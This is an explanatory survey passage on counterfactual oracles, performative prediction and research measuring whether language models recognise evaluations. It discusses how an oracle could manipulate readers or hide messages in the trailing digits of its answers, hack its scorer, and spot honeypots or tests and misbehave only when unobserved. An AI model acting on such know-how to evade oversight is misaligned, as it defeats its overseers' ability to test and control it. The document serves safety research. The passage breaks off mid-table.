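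An oracle scored on published answers would settle on 10.5, the solution to *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o* and the only prediction that comes true when published. Its record would be perfect, but would not show that it understands the company any better than the other oracle does, since 4.5 of the 10.5 results from the prediction itself. Anyone who compared the two oracles with the companies' accounts would still think it the better forecaster.

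Some situations have more than one self-confirming prediction. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast that it will survive may keep them calm and save it. An oracle scored on published answers could earn full marks with either forecast, so its reward gives it no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. The counterfactual oracle has to predict what customers will do if they see no forecast, and its answer cannot change that.

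### Training a network on erased answers

Armstrong tested the scoring scheme on 26 fictional companies. He drew their undisturbed profits at random around averages that ran from 23 for the first company down to −2 for the last. A very simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, predicted the profit of a company picked at random. The network learned from its error only if an erasure followed. If Alice read the prediction, the 70% and 60% rule changed the profit.

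At the start of training, the published predictions were more accurate than the erased ones, because publishing a bad prediction moves the company's profit towards it. Suppose the untrained network predicts 0 for a company that is due to make 20. If the prediction is erased, the network is wrong by 20. If Alice publishes it, the company makes only 14, so the network is wrong by 14.

Training reversed this. Once the network has learned to predict 20 for the same company, its prediction is correct if erased, but publishing it raises the profit to 26 and leaves it off by 6. Armstrong found that training reduced the error in erased episodes, but the error of published predictions never fell below a certain level. His profit formula implies that even a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 15 on published predictions.

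The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict what would happen if its predictions were not published, even though publishing them changes the outcome. It is not evidence about a system that wants to escape, because a network this small could not plan, hide a message or understand how Alice scored it. Claims about such a system rest on the argument about rewards.

A system that learns this way learns slowly. If erasures happen once in 100 questions, Alice has to ask about 50,000 questions to give it 500 training examples. A higher erasure rate would speed up learning, but she would lose more answers.

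The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the scheme as a form of supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that come with correct answers, called labels. An erasure means that the random device has picked the current episode as a training example. The oracle's answer has to stay in protected storage until the label exists, so that it can't affect the label. People may look at the question while they produce the label, but not at the oracle's answer.

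The random device picks training examples only after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot identify them in advance, just as it cannot identify randomly chosen checks. The post adds that the oracle should keep learning indefinitely so that it can adjust when the world changes, though it might perform very badly while adjusting.

### Which questions it can answer

The design puts no limit on the length of an answer, unlike the low-bandwidth oracle's short list. Alice can ask for many numbers at once and add up their scores:

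R = I_E · (S(*F*₁, *o*₁) + S(*F*₂, *o*₂) + … + S(*F*ₘ, *o*ₘ)).

The user can also ask for probabilities. If *F* is 1 when an earthquake occurs this year and 0 otherwise, the oracle reports the expected value of *F*, which is the probability of an earthquake. But the user cannot hold a long conversation with the oracle to clarify what she meant.

#### A machine must be able to find the truth

After an erasure, an automatic system has to determine the true value of *F*. It can do this for prices and rainfall, which somebody already records, but not for whether a new law was wise, which no instrument measures. Alice could supply the value herself, but Armstrong warns that this would take great discipline, since she would have to enter it dispassionately and without knowing the oracle's prediction.

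In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to the two oracle designs, in an announcement titled *Contest*. Some submissions showed that their writers had not understood how the oracles worked, so Armstrong (2019), in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, reminded entrants that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer.

One entrant to the contest proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its answer. A machine-learning model would score the prediction by its similarity to the posts that readers later voted highest. The entrant recognised that if this model was not secure, the oracle might write text to attack it instead of predicting the posts. Scoring a predicted price takes only subtraction, which leaves the oracle very little to attack. Questions that call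 for more judgement need more complicated scorers, which are harder to secure.

The answer must also be scored before the episode ends. To score an answer about whether a bridge will stand for 100 years, the scorer would need either a century-long episode or an earlier proxy, such as the amount of rust after five years. With that proxy, the oracle would predict the amount of rust rather than whether the bridge will stand.

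#### No second attempt after an erasure

When an erasure happens, Alice receives no answer to her question. Armstrong says she must not ask a second oracle until the first has received its reward. Her actions in the rare episodes that end in erasure determine the first oracle's answers in all other episodes.

The company that makes 6 without a prediction shows why. Suppose Alice always asks again after an erasure until she gets an answer she can read. The first oracle is then scored only in episodes where she later reads another oracle's answer, which changes the profit. If the later oracle would answer 6, the first oracle's best answer is 7.8. But the later oracle is also scored only when its answer is erased and Alice reads another one. The only answer they can all give consistently is 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

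Alice no longer needs a forecast once the wheat price or the profit is known, so when an answer is erased, she has to do without it. She should therefore not use the design for a decision that she couldn't make without a forecast.

#### The answer describes a world in which nobody read it

*Contest* warns that a counterfactual oracle's answer may not mean anything real to its readers, because it describes a world in which nobody reads it. How much this matters depends on whether reading the answer changes the outcome. People's reactions to an earthquake forecast don't affect the earthquake, so the forecast is equally good whether or not anyone reads it. A company's profit, however, may differ if people read the prediction. In Armstrong's example, Alice could correct for this by multiplying each prediction by 1.3, but only because she knows exactly how the public responds.

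The difference between the two worlds is useful for warnings. If the oracle predicts that a flood will kill 300 people, officials can evacuate the valley and make the prediction false without reducing the oracle's reward.

However, this depends on what the officials would do without a forecast. Suppose they find a missing forecast alarming and always evacuate the valley after an erasure. The oracle then correctly predicts no deaths, because the valley will be empty in the only episodes that are scored. On most days the officials read that prediction, conclude that the valley is safe and don't evacuate anyone. They can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance to act after an erasure as if they had never had an oracle.

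Alice can also use such a commitment to get answers she could not ask for directly. *Contest* gives the example of choosing which of a million research projects to fund. Alice commits to funding two randomly chosen teams if an erasure happens, and to comparing their work after a year. She then asks which team would most consistently do better than a randomly chosen rival. If no erasure happens, she reads the answer and funds that team.

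One way to score this question is to count an erasure only if the random draw includes the team the oracle named. With a million teams, the draw would include that team about 2 times in a million, so with an erasure rate of 1 in 100, the answer would count about once in 50 million questions. That rate is enough for an ideal reward maximiser, which responds to any difference in expected reward. A system that has to learn from scored examples would almost never receive one, so Alice would need a much shorter list of teams.

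## What a counterfactual oracle still has to assume

A counterfactual oracle may know everything about the scheme except whether an erasure will follow the answer it is about to give.

### The one bit

An oracle that knows an erasure is coming does no harm, because it answers as accurately as it can and nobody reads the answer. The danger arises when the oracle knows people will read its answer. Accuracy then earns it nothing, so any slight preference it has apart from the reward will decide what it says. Alice could not detect this from the scores, because only the unread answers are scored, and those would all be accurate.

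Training might leave an oracle with such a stray preference. Suppose a manipulative answer is worth 0.5 to it if people read the answer, and costs it 100 in accuracy if an erasure happens. If *c* is the oracle's credence that an erasure will happen, manipulation pays when

(1 − *c*) × 0.5 > *c* × 100.

At a credence of 1%, manipulation has an expected gain of 0.495 and an expected loss of 1, so the oracle answers honestly. At 0.1%, the expected gain is about 0.5 and the expected loss is only 0.1, so it manipulates. The expected gain and loss are equal at a credence of 1 in 201. An oracle with no stray preference would answer honestly at any credence above zero.

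The oracle in this example can turn to manipulation without being certain that people will read its answer. If Alice erases 1 answer in 100, a clue that is just over twice as likely before a read answer as before an erased one is enough to make it manipulate. For example, if she switches erasures off for urgent questions because she can't risk losing those answers, the oracle can infer from the urgency that she will read what it writes. Erasing 1 answer in 10 would protect her more, since the clue would have to be about 22 times as likely, but she would lose ten times as many answers.

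A better remedy is to apply the draw to every question alike, and only after the oracle has stored an answer it can no longer change. The random device must also be unpredictable. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula and a starting value, and an oracle that worked out both could predict the draw. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the same procedure in an earlier blog post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure generator in practice, but he wanted to know that one was available for extreme cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke's arbitrarily intelligent oracle would be one of those cases.

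A late draw prevents clues, but it doesn't raise the oracle's credence above the true erasure rate. If manipulation were worth 2 instead of 0.5, its expected gain at a 1% erasure rate would be 1.98, and the oracle would manipulate without any clue. Alice also has to honour the draw, because if the oracle expects her to cancel an erasure whenever she badly needs the answer, urgency becomes a clue again.

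The loss is 100 only if the manipulative answer is badly wrong, and it may be almost exactly right. An oracle that answers 210.000137 instead of 210 loses only about 0.00000002 under the squared-error rule, so even a very weak stray preference would be enough to make it hide a message in the last digits. It could fit little into a single number but much more into a forecast of thousands of numbers. Alice could have a machine round every number before she reads it, which would bring the design closer to the low-bandwidth oracle.

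### Ordinary training on randomly chosen cases

Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the scheme as supervised learning. Dai credited Christiano with the same idea under the name *counterfactual oversight*.

Christiano started from the usual way of building such a system, in which developers collect and label examples, train the system on them and then deploy it. This can fail if the world changes until the old examples are no longer relevant, or if the examples contain a coincidence that the system mistakes for a rule. For instance, a flood forecaster trained on ten dry years may learn that the river never rises in March.

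Counterfactual oversight deals with both problems by training the system on a random sample of the cases it meets after deployment. If the system cannot predict which cases the developers will check, it cannot distinguish them from the rest, so good behaviour on the checked cases is evidence of good behaviour on the others.

This guarantee limits how often the system goes wrong but doesn't rule out failure. Suppose Alice has scored 500 erased answers and none was badly wrong. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all the oracle's answers are badly wrong. But if she erases 1 answer in 100, people have read the other 49,500, and nearly 300 of those could be badly wrong. That may be acceptable for wheat prices, but it doesn't protect against an escape message, which has to reach a reader only once.

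Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument is meant to rule out even one such message. They reason from what the oracle is trying to achieve, so the argument holds only if the oracle is in fact trying to maximise the reward they define. Dai thought they were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs "both safe and useful", and his post lists problems that remain. For example, if an oracle cannot predict exactly what a human expert would write, its nearest approximation might be a human-like agent with values that no human has.

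### A scorer that nobody can influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke make safety conditional on an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate. Dai at first thought this condition was easy to meet. He wrote that if only the scorer receives the answer during a training episode, and it only measures the distance between two numbers, the oracle can neither manipulate the scorer nor make its own prediction come true.

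Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the machine computing the score is a physical part of the world the oracle can affect. Making that machine very hard to hack is the same kind of task as making a box very hard to escape from, because the developers would still be running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller when the machine only stores an answer and compares it with an independent label. Turner's point still holds for a worst-case oracle, but a scorer that only subtracts gives a weaker oracle far fewer flaws to exploit than a human judge does.

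Dai's list includes a threat he called *reward takeover*, which involves no attack by the oracle. Suppose the honest forecast for the wheat price is 210, but the oracle thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile group will have seized Alice's price source by 1 June and will enter 400. The oracle's best answer is then the value it expects the scorer to use, which is 0.9 × 210 + 0.1 × 400 = 229. Usually no erasure happens, and Alice reads 229. The hostile group has then influenced her decision before seizing anything, even though the oracle has no stray preference and has tampered with nothing.

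In a related problem, which Dai lists as *benign induction*, simulators take the place of the hostile group. The oracle might believe that it is in a simulation and that the simulators will change the training signal at a particular moment. As in Bostrom's anthropic capture, this belief can affect its answers even if no simulators exist. Alice can reduce the risk of a takeover on Earth by asking questions with quick results and checking several independent sources, but neither measure changes what the oracle believes about simulators.

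### The goal that training produces

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the numbers in a network step by step to reduce its error. In response to Turner's objection, Christiano argued that this would not push a system towards hacking its scorer, so the real question was what goal the trained system would end up with. Researchers call this the problem of *inner alignment*. A system may score well in training while pursuing something else.

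Dai worked through what this meant for the oracle. Several different goals would lead to the same answers as long as the oracle had no way of tampering with anything:

| Goal | In ordinary training | If the oracle finds a way out of its box |
|---|---|---|
| Make the scoring machine report a small error | Accurate answers | May alter the machine |
| Make the answer match the true value | Accurate answers | May change the true value |
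| Match the true value while treating it as beyond its influence | Accurate answers | Still gives accurate answers |

Dai first thought the second goal would be safe, then noticed it was not. An oracle that has predicted a wheat price of 210 could satisfy it by buying and selling wheat until the price reached 210. Only the third goal is safe, and it requires the oracle to ignore a power it may have. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether training could be made to produce one. Scoring can't favor the third goal, because all three oracles earn the same scores.

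He later added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind. He still thought supervised learning had some advantages over reinforcement learning. The scorer is usually simpler, though he no longer wanted safety to depend on that. The system also doesn't try random actions, so it can't find a hack by accident. But if training produces a system with its own goals, that system may deliberately hack the scorer.

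#### Caring only about the present question

Episodic reward raises the same difficulty. The designers can score each question separately, but the trained oracle may still care about later ones. In the comments on Dai's post, a reader named Ofer described a simple training method that produces this result. The method keeps the system unchanged after a successful episode and replaces it with a random one after a failure. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 episodes. A system that succeeds 99% of the time, because it uses each episode to make later questions easier, has about a 60% chance. The method therefore favours the system that plans ahead, even though it scores each episode separately.

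Dai replied that gradient descent works differently. If a system gives up some accuracy now to do better later, the adjustment after the current episode reflects only the lost accuracy and pushes the system away from that behaviour. Ofer agreed, but thought his argument still applied to evolutionary methods. Christiano added that most training algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising the reward within each episode.

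Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, was less reassured. Some training compares systems over many episodes, which directly rewards planning ahead. Even where it doesn't, a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler, and so easier for training to find, than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary. Dai thought this unlikely for an oracle that gives one answer per episode, because gradient descent could gradually reduce how far ahead the oracle looks. But he concluded that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should try to solve the general problem instead of ruling out failures one at a time.

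An oracle that cared only about the present episode could still behave oddly. Ofer imagined one that arranges for many copies of itself to run in conditions where they are almost sure to get a perfect score. It doesn't care about the copies, but the more of them there are, the more likely it is to be one of them. Christiano answered that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared then, but that doesn't settle what the oracle would do if its first opportunity came after training.

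### Other forecasts in the erased world

A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that several organisations might build counterfactual oracles independently. When one oracle's answer is erased, people would still read the other oracles' answers, so the oracles could learn from one another's published predictions and end up making manipulative ones.

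Armstrong's company, which makes a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a prediction, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, and each erases 1% of its answers independently of the other. When the first firm erases an answer, the public nearly always reads the second firm's prediction and reacts to it. If both oracles give the same answer *o*, it must satisfy

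*o* = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. That is almost the self-confirming prediction of 10.5 and far from 6, although both firms have followed the design correctly.

The firms could solve this by sharing a random device, so that both answers disappear together, but they would have to trust each other enough to share one. If they kept separate devices, they could count only the episodes in which both answers happened to disappear. That would be 1 episode in 10,000 with two firms, and 1 in a million with three.

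The oracle's own earlier answers can leak in the same way. Suppose Alice asks about the same company every day, and people who miss today's prediction rely on yesterday's. The first answer is 6. On the second day, people in the erased world have read the 6, so the answer is 7.8. The third is 8.88, the fourth is about 9.5, and the series continues towards 10.5. Each answer is correct for its erased world, and even an oracle that considers only the present question would produce the whole series. To get only undisturbed forecasts, Alice would have to ask just once, or ask about something that the earlier answers had not affected.

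### The twin diagram

Tom Everitt and three colleagues at DeepMind formalized the design in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a round node for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow shows that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

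An ordinary oracle can have an incentive to influence the world. For example, it might predict that a share will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the oracle then gets the highest possible score.

The counterfactual oracle's diagram is a *twin network*, with one world in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The two worlds share the causes that the answer cannot affect, such as the weather that determines the wheat harvest.

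The diagram shows the incentive that the design is supposed to create but omits the random draw that creates it, so the one-bit assumption does not appear. If someone added the draw as a round node, a leak would be a dotted arrow from that node to the oracle's decision. A way of tampering with the stored score would be another missing arrow. The diagram cannot show whether a real machine allows the leak or the tampering, since its conclusions depend on people having drawn the right arrows.

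It also describes an agent that pursues the reward written in the diamond. Everitt and his colleagues acknowledge that this reward can be "a kind of fiction". If training stops before deployment, the system receives no further reward and stays as training left it. They expect it to act as if it were still maximising the training reward, and Dai's three goals show how much depends on that expectation.

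### Erasures that happen only in the plan

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) removes the need to hide the bit. His oracle uses two models of the world. The first is a *learning world*, which it builds from everything it has observed. The second is a *planning world*, a copy that the designers have edited so that people always see a blank screen. A question then goes through these steps:

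1. The oracle uses the planning world to predict what will happen after people see the blank screen.
2. It finds the answer that best describes this outcome.
3. It displays that answer in the real world, where people read it.

Nothing is actually erased, so Alice loses no answers. The design allows the oracle to be certain that she will read every one, because the oracle chooses its answer by how well it does in the planning world, where nobody reads anything. The design relies on a form of indifference and no longer needs the oracle to be uncertain.

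The oracle still has to learn to predict how people respond to a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. Holtman describes the random erasures in the 2017 design as a kind of exploration that supplies this experience. He suggests that an oracle might instead learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little about the current question as a blank screen. That may work for predicting wheat prices, but it would be less reliable if a blank screen alarmed people, since an unrelated answer would not alarm them in the same way.

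Holtman's oracle must also have a planning model that its designers can find and edit. They could build this into a new system, but an ordinary neural network has no separate planning model in which they could blank the screen. As with real erasures, people in the planning world must not turn to a second oracle when they see the blank screen.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Machine learning researchers study how forecasts influence their own outcomes, an effect they call *performative prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this work, describes the effect as common and as something to expect whenever a model makes predictions about people.

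A prediction can change the behaviour it predicts even if the system making it has no such goal. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice in five rounds. After each round, they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted their behaviour. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that the AI had improved. Scoring predictions that nobody had seen would avoid that mistake, so erasures can be useful even for a system that has no goals.

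The influence becomes more worrying when several predictions would each come true if made. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to answer questions without having goals of its own. The paper concedes that even a pure predictor could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would produce a predictor that exploits this choice. Everitt and his colleagues expect a system trained on independent labels to keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even where they do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways this could fail. Developers or markets might select the predictors with the best records, which would favour those that make their own predictions come true. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise differently once it is in use and knows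 that it can affect the outcome. The paper proposes zero-sum competition as a remedy, so that one predictor's gain is another's loss. A predictor would then gain nothing by making the world easier for everyone to predict.

#### Forecasts for each possible reaction

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In their simplified model, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak it predicts, and any lower forecast is wrong because the outbreak then happens. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, many cases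 without distancing and few with it, which are both correct whatever the officials do.

The usual scoring rules may still reward a false forecast. Suppose the true chance of an outbreak is 50% if officials close the schools and 90% if they only hand out masks. The officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast risk. An honest forecaster leads them to close the schools and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A dishonest forecaster puts the risk at 95% with closed schools and 90% with masks, so the officials hand out masks and the expected squared error falls to 0.09. Because the schools stay open, nobody discovers that the forecast for closing them was false.

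Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules fail in general here, and offer two solutions. The first adds a proper scoring rule to a score for how well the decision turns out for the people who make it. The second penalizes the forecaster only for the estimated gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. In the school example, the penalties of 0.25 and 0.09 are entirely due to chance, so under the second rule an honest forecast would receive no penalty whichever policy the officials chose, and the forecaster would gain nothing by steering them. Erasing the forecast before the officials see it would also remove that gain, but would produce scores only for the policies they choose without a forecast.

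#### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, rejects asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because someone who has read the answer is not in that world and knew when asking that they would not be. The objection matters only where reading the answer changes the outcome, and even there it is weak for warnings, such as flood warnings.

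Heitzig's alternative accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, but doesn't let the oracle choose between those answers. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors would react to the number, so either 10% or 90% would come true if the oracle announced it. An oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company. Heitzig would have it report a set of values instead, under a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if people adopted any part of it as their answer, including the outcome if they got no answer. The oracle must report the smallest set that meets this condition, and Heitzig proves that one always exists.

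For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption, the answer can be a range. It runs from the outcome without any forecast, which is the counterfactual oracle's answer, to the self-confirming prediction, which somebody would reach by asking again and again. The same rule would give a range from 6 to 10.5 for Armstrong's company, assuming that people respond to a range as they would to some number inside it.

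A range is less useful to an investor than a single number, and it may leave out some self-fulfilling values. If the founder's outcome would be low without a forecast, an oracle that starts from that outcome might never reach 90%, so Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value. Both versions need honest estimates of how people would react to each possible answer, although nobody will ever announce most of those answers. He also notes that proper scoring rules are hard to design for forecasts of sets. A counterfactual oracle has a simple score to learn from whenever an erasure happens.

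## What current AI systems know about their own situation

Containment proposals were written before the systems they describe existed, so their assumptions about what a system would know about its box, its tests and its scorer were guesses. Researchers can now measure what language models know about their own situation. The results matter most for designs that need a system to overlook a tripwire or mistake a simulation for the real world. They matter much less for the low-bandwidth oracle, which cannot send a dangerous answer regardless of what it knows.

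### Facts, recognition and action

*Situational awareness* is a system's knowledge of what it is, how it was made and its current circumstances, along with its ability to use that knowledge. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) divides it into self-knowledge, inferences about the present situation, and action based on both. *Evaluation awareness*, a part of situational awareness, is a system's recognition that it is being tested.

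Suppose a model that works in a company's accounts department comes across a payment system with no password. The overseers have planted it as a honeypot. Three separate things could be true of the model:

- *It has the facts.* If somebody asks, it can explain that developers plant such opportunities to see what a model will do.
- *It recognises the present case.* It classifies this particular payment system as a plant.
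- *It acts differently as a result.* It leaves the money alone, although it would have taken it from a system it believed to be real.

Researchers can use a quiz to check whether a model knows facts about its situation. They have to give it both tests and real tasks to find out whether it can tell them apart. To show that recognising a test changes its behaviour, they have to compare its behaviour with and without that recognition, keeping everything else the same. A model may know all about honeypots and still fail to notice that a chance to steal money is one. It may also notice and leave the money alone because it would never have stolen it anyway.

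A model can also write that it thinks it is in a test, which researchers call *verbalised* evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as three different things. This separation has some experimental support. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test and to act on that recognition vary independently.

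### From a forecast to a test

Cognitive scientists used the term "situational awareness" for people before anyone applied it to AI. To them, it meant perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and predicting what will happen next, as *AI Awareness* (2025) summarises. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, applied the term to AI in a 2022 essay on how ordinary training might lead to an AI takeover. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann adopted it in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* to mean a system's ability to identify knowledge relevant to itself and use it when acting. Both works were mainly forecasts about future systems.

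In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can use facts from training that appear nowhere in the prompt. This kind of awareness would need that ability, which they call *out-of-context reasoning*. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of a test, without any worked examples, and then gave them the test. A description might say that a certain chatbot always answers in German. To pass, the model must answer in German when it plays that chatbot, even though the prompt doesn't mention the language. To the researchers' surprise, models succeeded.

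A model may be able to apply a description of a secret tripwire that it saw only in its training text, which could help it avoid the tripwire. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model could use such knowledge to score well on safety tests and then take harmful actions after deployment. But their experiment tested only one part of situational awareness. The models had to apply a fact about a chatbot, and did not have to work out that they were chatbots.

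The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests what models know about their own situation with more than 13,000 questions and instruction-following tasks in seven categories. In the Stages category, models read short texts and decide whether each comes from an evaluation or from deployment. A model could do well on many of the other questions by knowing facts about language models, so its score on Stages is better evidence of whether it would recognise a test.

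By 2024, models were also commenting on tests without being asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first such report to Claude 3 Opus, which speculated during a retrieval task that part of its prompt had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

### Telling tests from real use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell evaluations from real use. Nine frontier models classified 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, as one or the other.

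The usual score for this task is the *AUROC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1. Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on *agentic* transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

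Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and transcripts. Their collection had 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the user wanted to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation:

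P(eval) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *K*,

where *K* is the number of questions and each *v* is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment".

All twelve models did much better than chance. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within this collection, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's earlier ones. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts differ.

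#### Sources of error

Models that seem to recognize tests may partly be recognizing which model wrote the replies. Real transcripts include a model's replies, and models write in different styles. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations between users and each of the six. The identity of the model in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, when it should have explained none. Every judge thought that conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use. Mixing conversations from several models can therefore produce the wrong ranking.

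Whether a model identifies a test also depends on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind the task, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. The two answers are compatible, because one of the benchmarks, GDPval, consists of practical work of the kind people pay for. But a tester who asked only about motives would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was unaware of the test.

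Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could hide its ability by deliberately getting some answers wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested for this. They also measured only whether models can recognise tests, not whether models do so unprompted and act on it.

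#### What the score leaves out

Two models can both have an AUROC of 0.75 and still pose very different risks. Suppose model A labels 75% of tests and 75% of real tasks correctly. Model B can't distinguish half of the real tasks from tests, but recognises the other half with certainty, perhaps because they contain something no tester could fake.

Suppose that both models are misaligned and misbehave only when they judge a task to be real. Model A will misbehave in a quarter of its tests, so the testers will soon catch it. Model B will pass every test and misbehave in half of its real tasks. The important figure for containment is therefore how often a model can be nearly certain that nobody is testing it, and an average over all transcripts does not measure that.

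### What gives a test away

Many benchmarks use the same few formats, such as multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, and real users rarely write that way. A model could therefore distinguish most tests from most conversations by their format, without any concept of a test.

Researchers often look for signs that a model recognises a test by using a *linear probe*, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports an experiment that varied the format of a prompt separately from its purpose. The probes overwhelmingly responded to the standard benchmark format and did not generalise to prompts written as free text. A probe that seems to detect that a model recognises a test may therefore detect only that the prompt looks like a benchmark question.

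This objection is strongest against probes trained on ordinary benchmarks. It is weaker against the agentic transcripts on which Needham and colleagues' models scored highest, because these are long records of work, not exam questions. Larger models also appear to use better evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models rely more on format and larger ones more on context. The researchers had models explain each classification, and a second model sorted the explanations into types such as task formatting, memorisation and reasoning about the test itself. A written explanation does not always give the real cause of an answer, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the clues.

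*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios where an AI agent has an opportunity to misbehave, the agent's awareness of being tested depended much more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the setting was realistic. For instance, a model placed in a convincing simulated office with hundreds of emails might still suspect a test if it is given an assignment that no employer would give. An implausible honeypot can arouse suspicion in the same way.

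A model that responds only to format, with no concept of a test, can still look safer in tests than in use, for example if a multiple-choice layout makes it more cautious. Santos-Grueiro called this incidental dependence on a test signal. New formats would remove this error, but they would not help against a model that recognises tests by the tasks they contain.

### What models represent and what they write

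A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal signs of this recognition with written ones in six open models. To measure the internal signs, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction in the model's activation space, then scored each new prompt by the position of its activations along that direction.

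In all six models, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best-performing layer. Each model then gave 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty benchmark, and GPT-5.4 checked them for signs that the model had recognised a test. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

The internal and written signals also tended to pick out different prompts as tests. The correlation between them never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would mean that they ranked the prompts identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. For four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than the researchers got from a random direction. Either the models recognised tests and rarely said so, or the probe was largely measuring something else, such as format. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator"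 side, the models wrote more about being in a test, which is some evidence that the two signals are connected.

The same researchers also studied two models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training. The internal distinction was already there after the models had learned to predict text, before anyone had trained them to behave as assistants. Training on example conversations then made it clearer. Developers therefore can't avoid it just by leaving safety tests out of later training. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that the distinction also grows with model size.

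#### How often models mention a test

Rates of stated awareness vary greatly between studies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) gives rates for 15 reasoning models in an experiment on whether models admit to being influenced by a user's preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives rates of *grader awareness*, in which a model reasons about how its work will be scored.

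| Models and tasks | Share with stated awareness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, honesty questions | 0.17% to 6.1% of answers | Heidari and colleagues |
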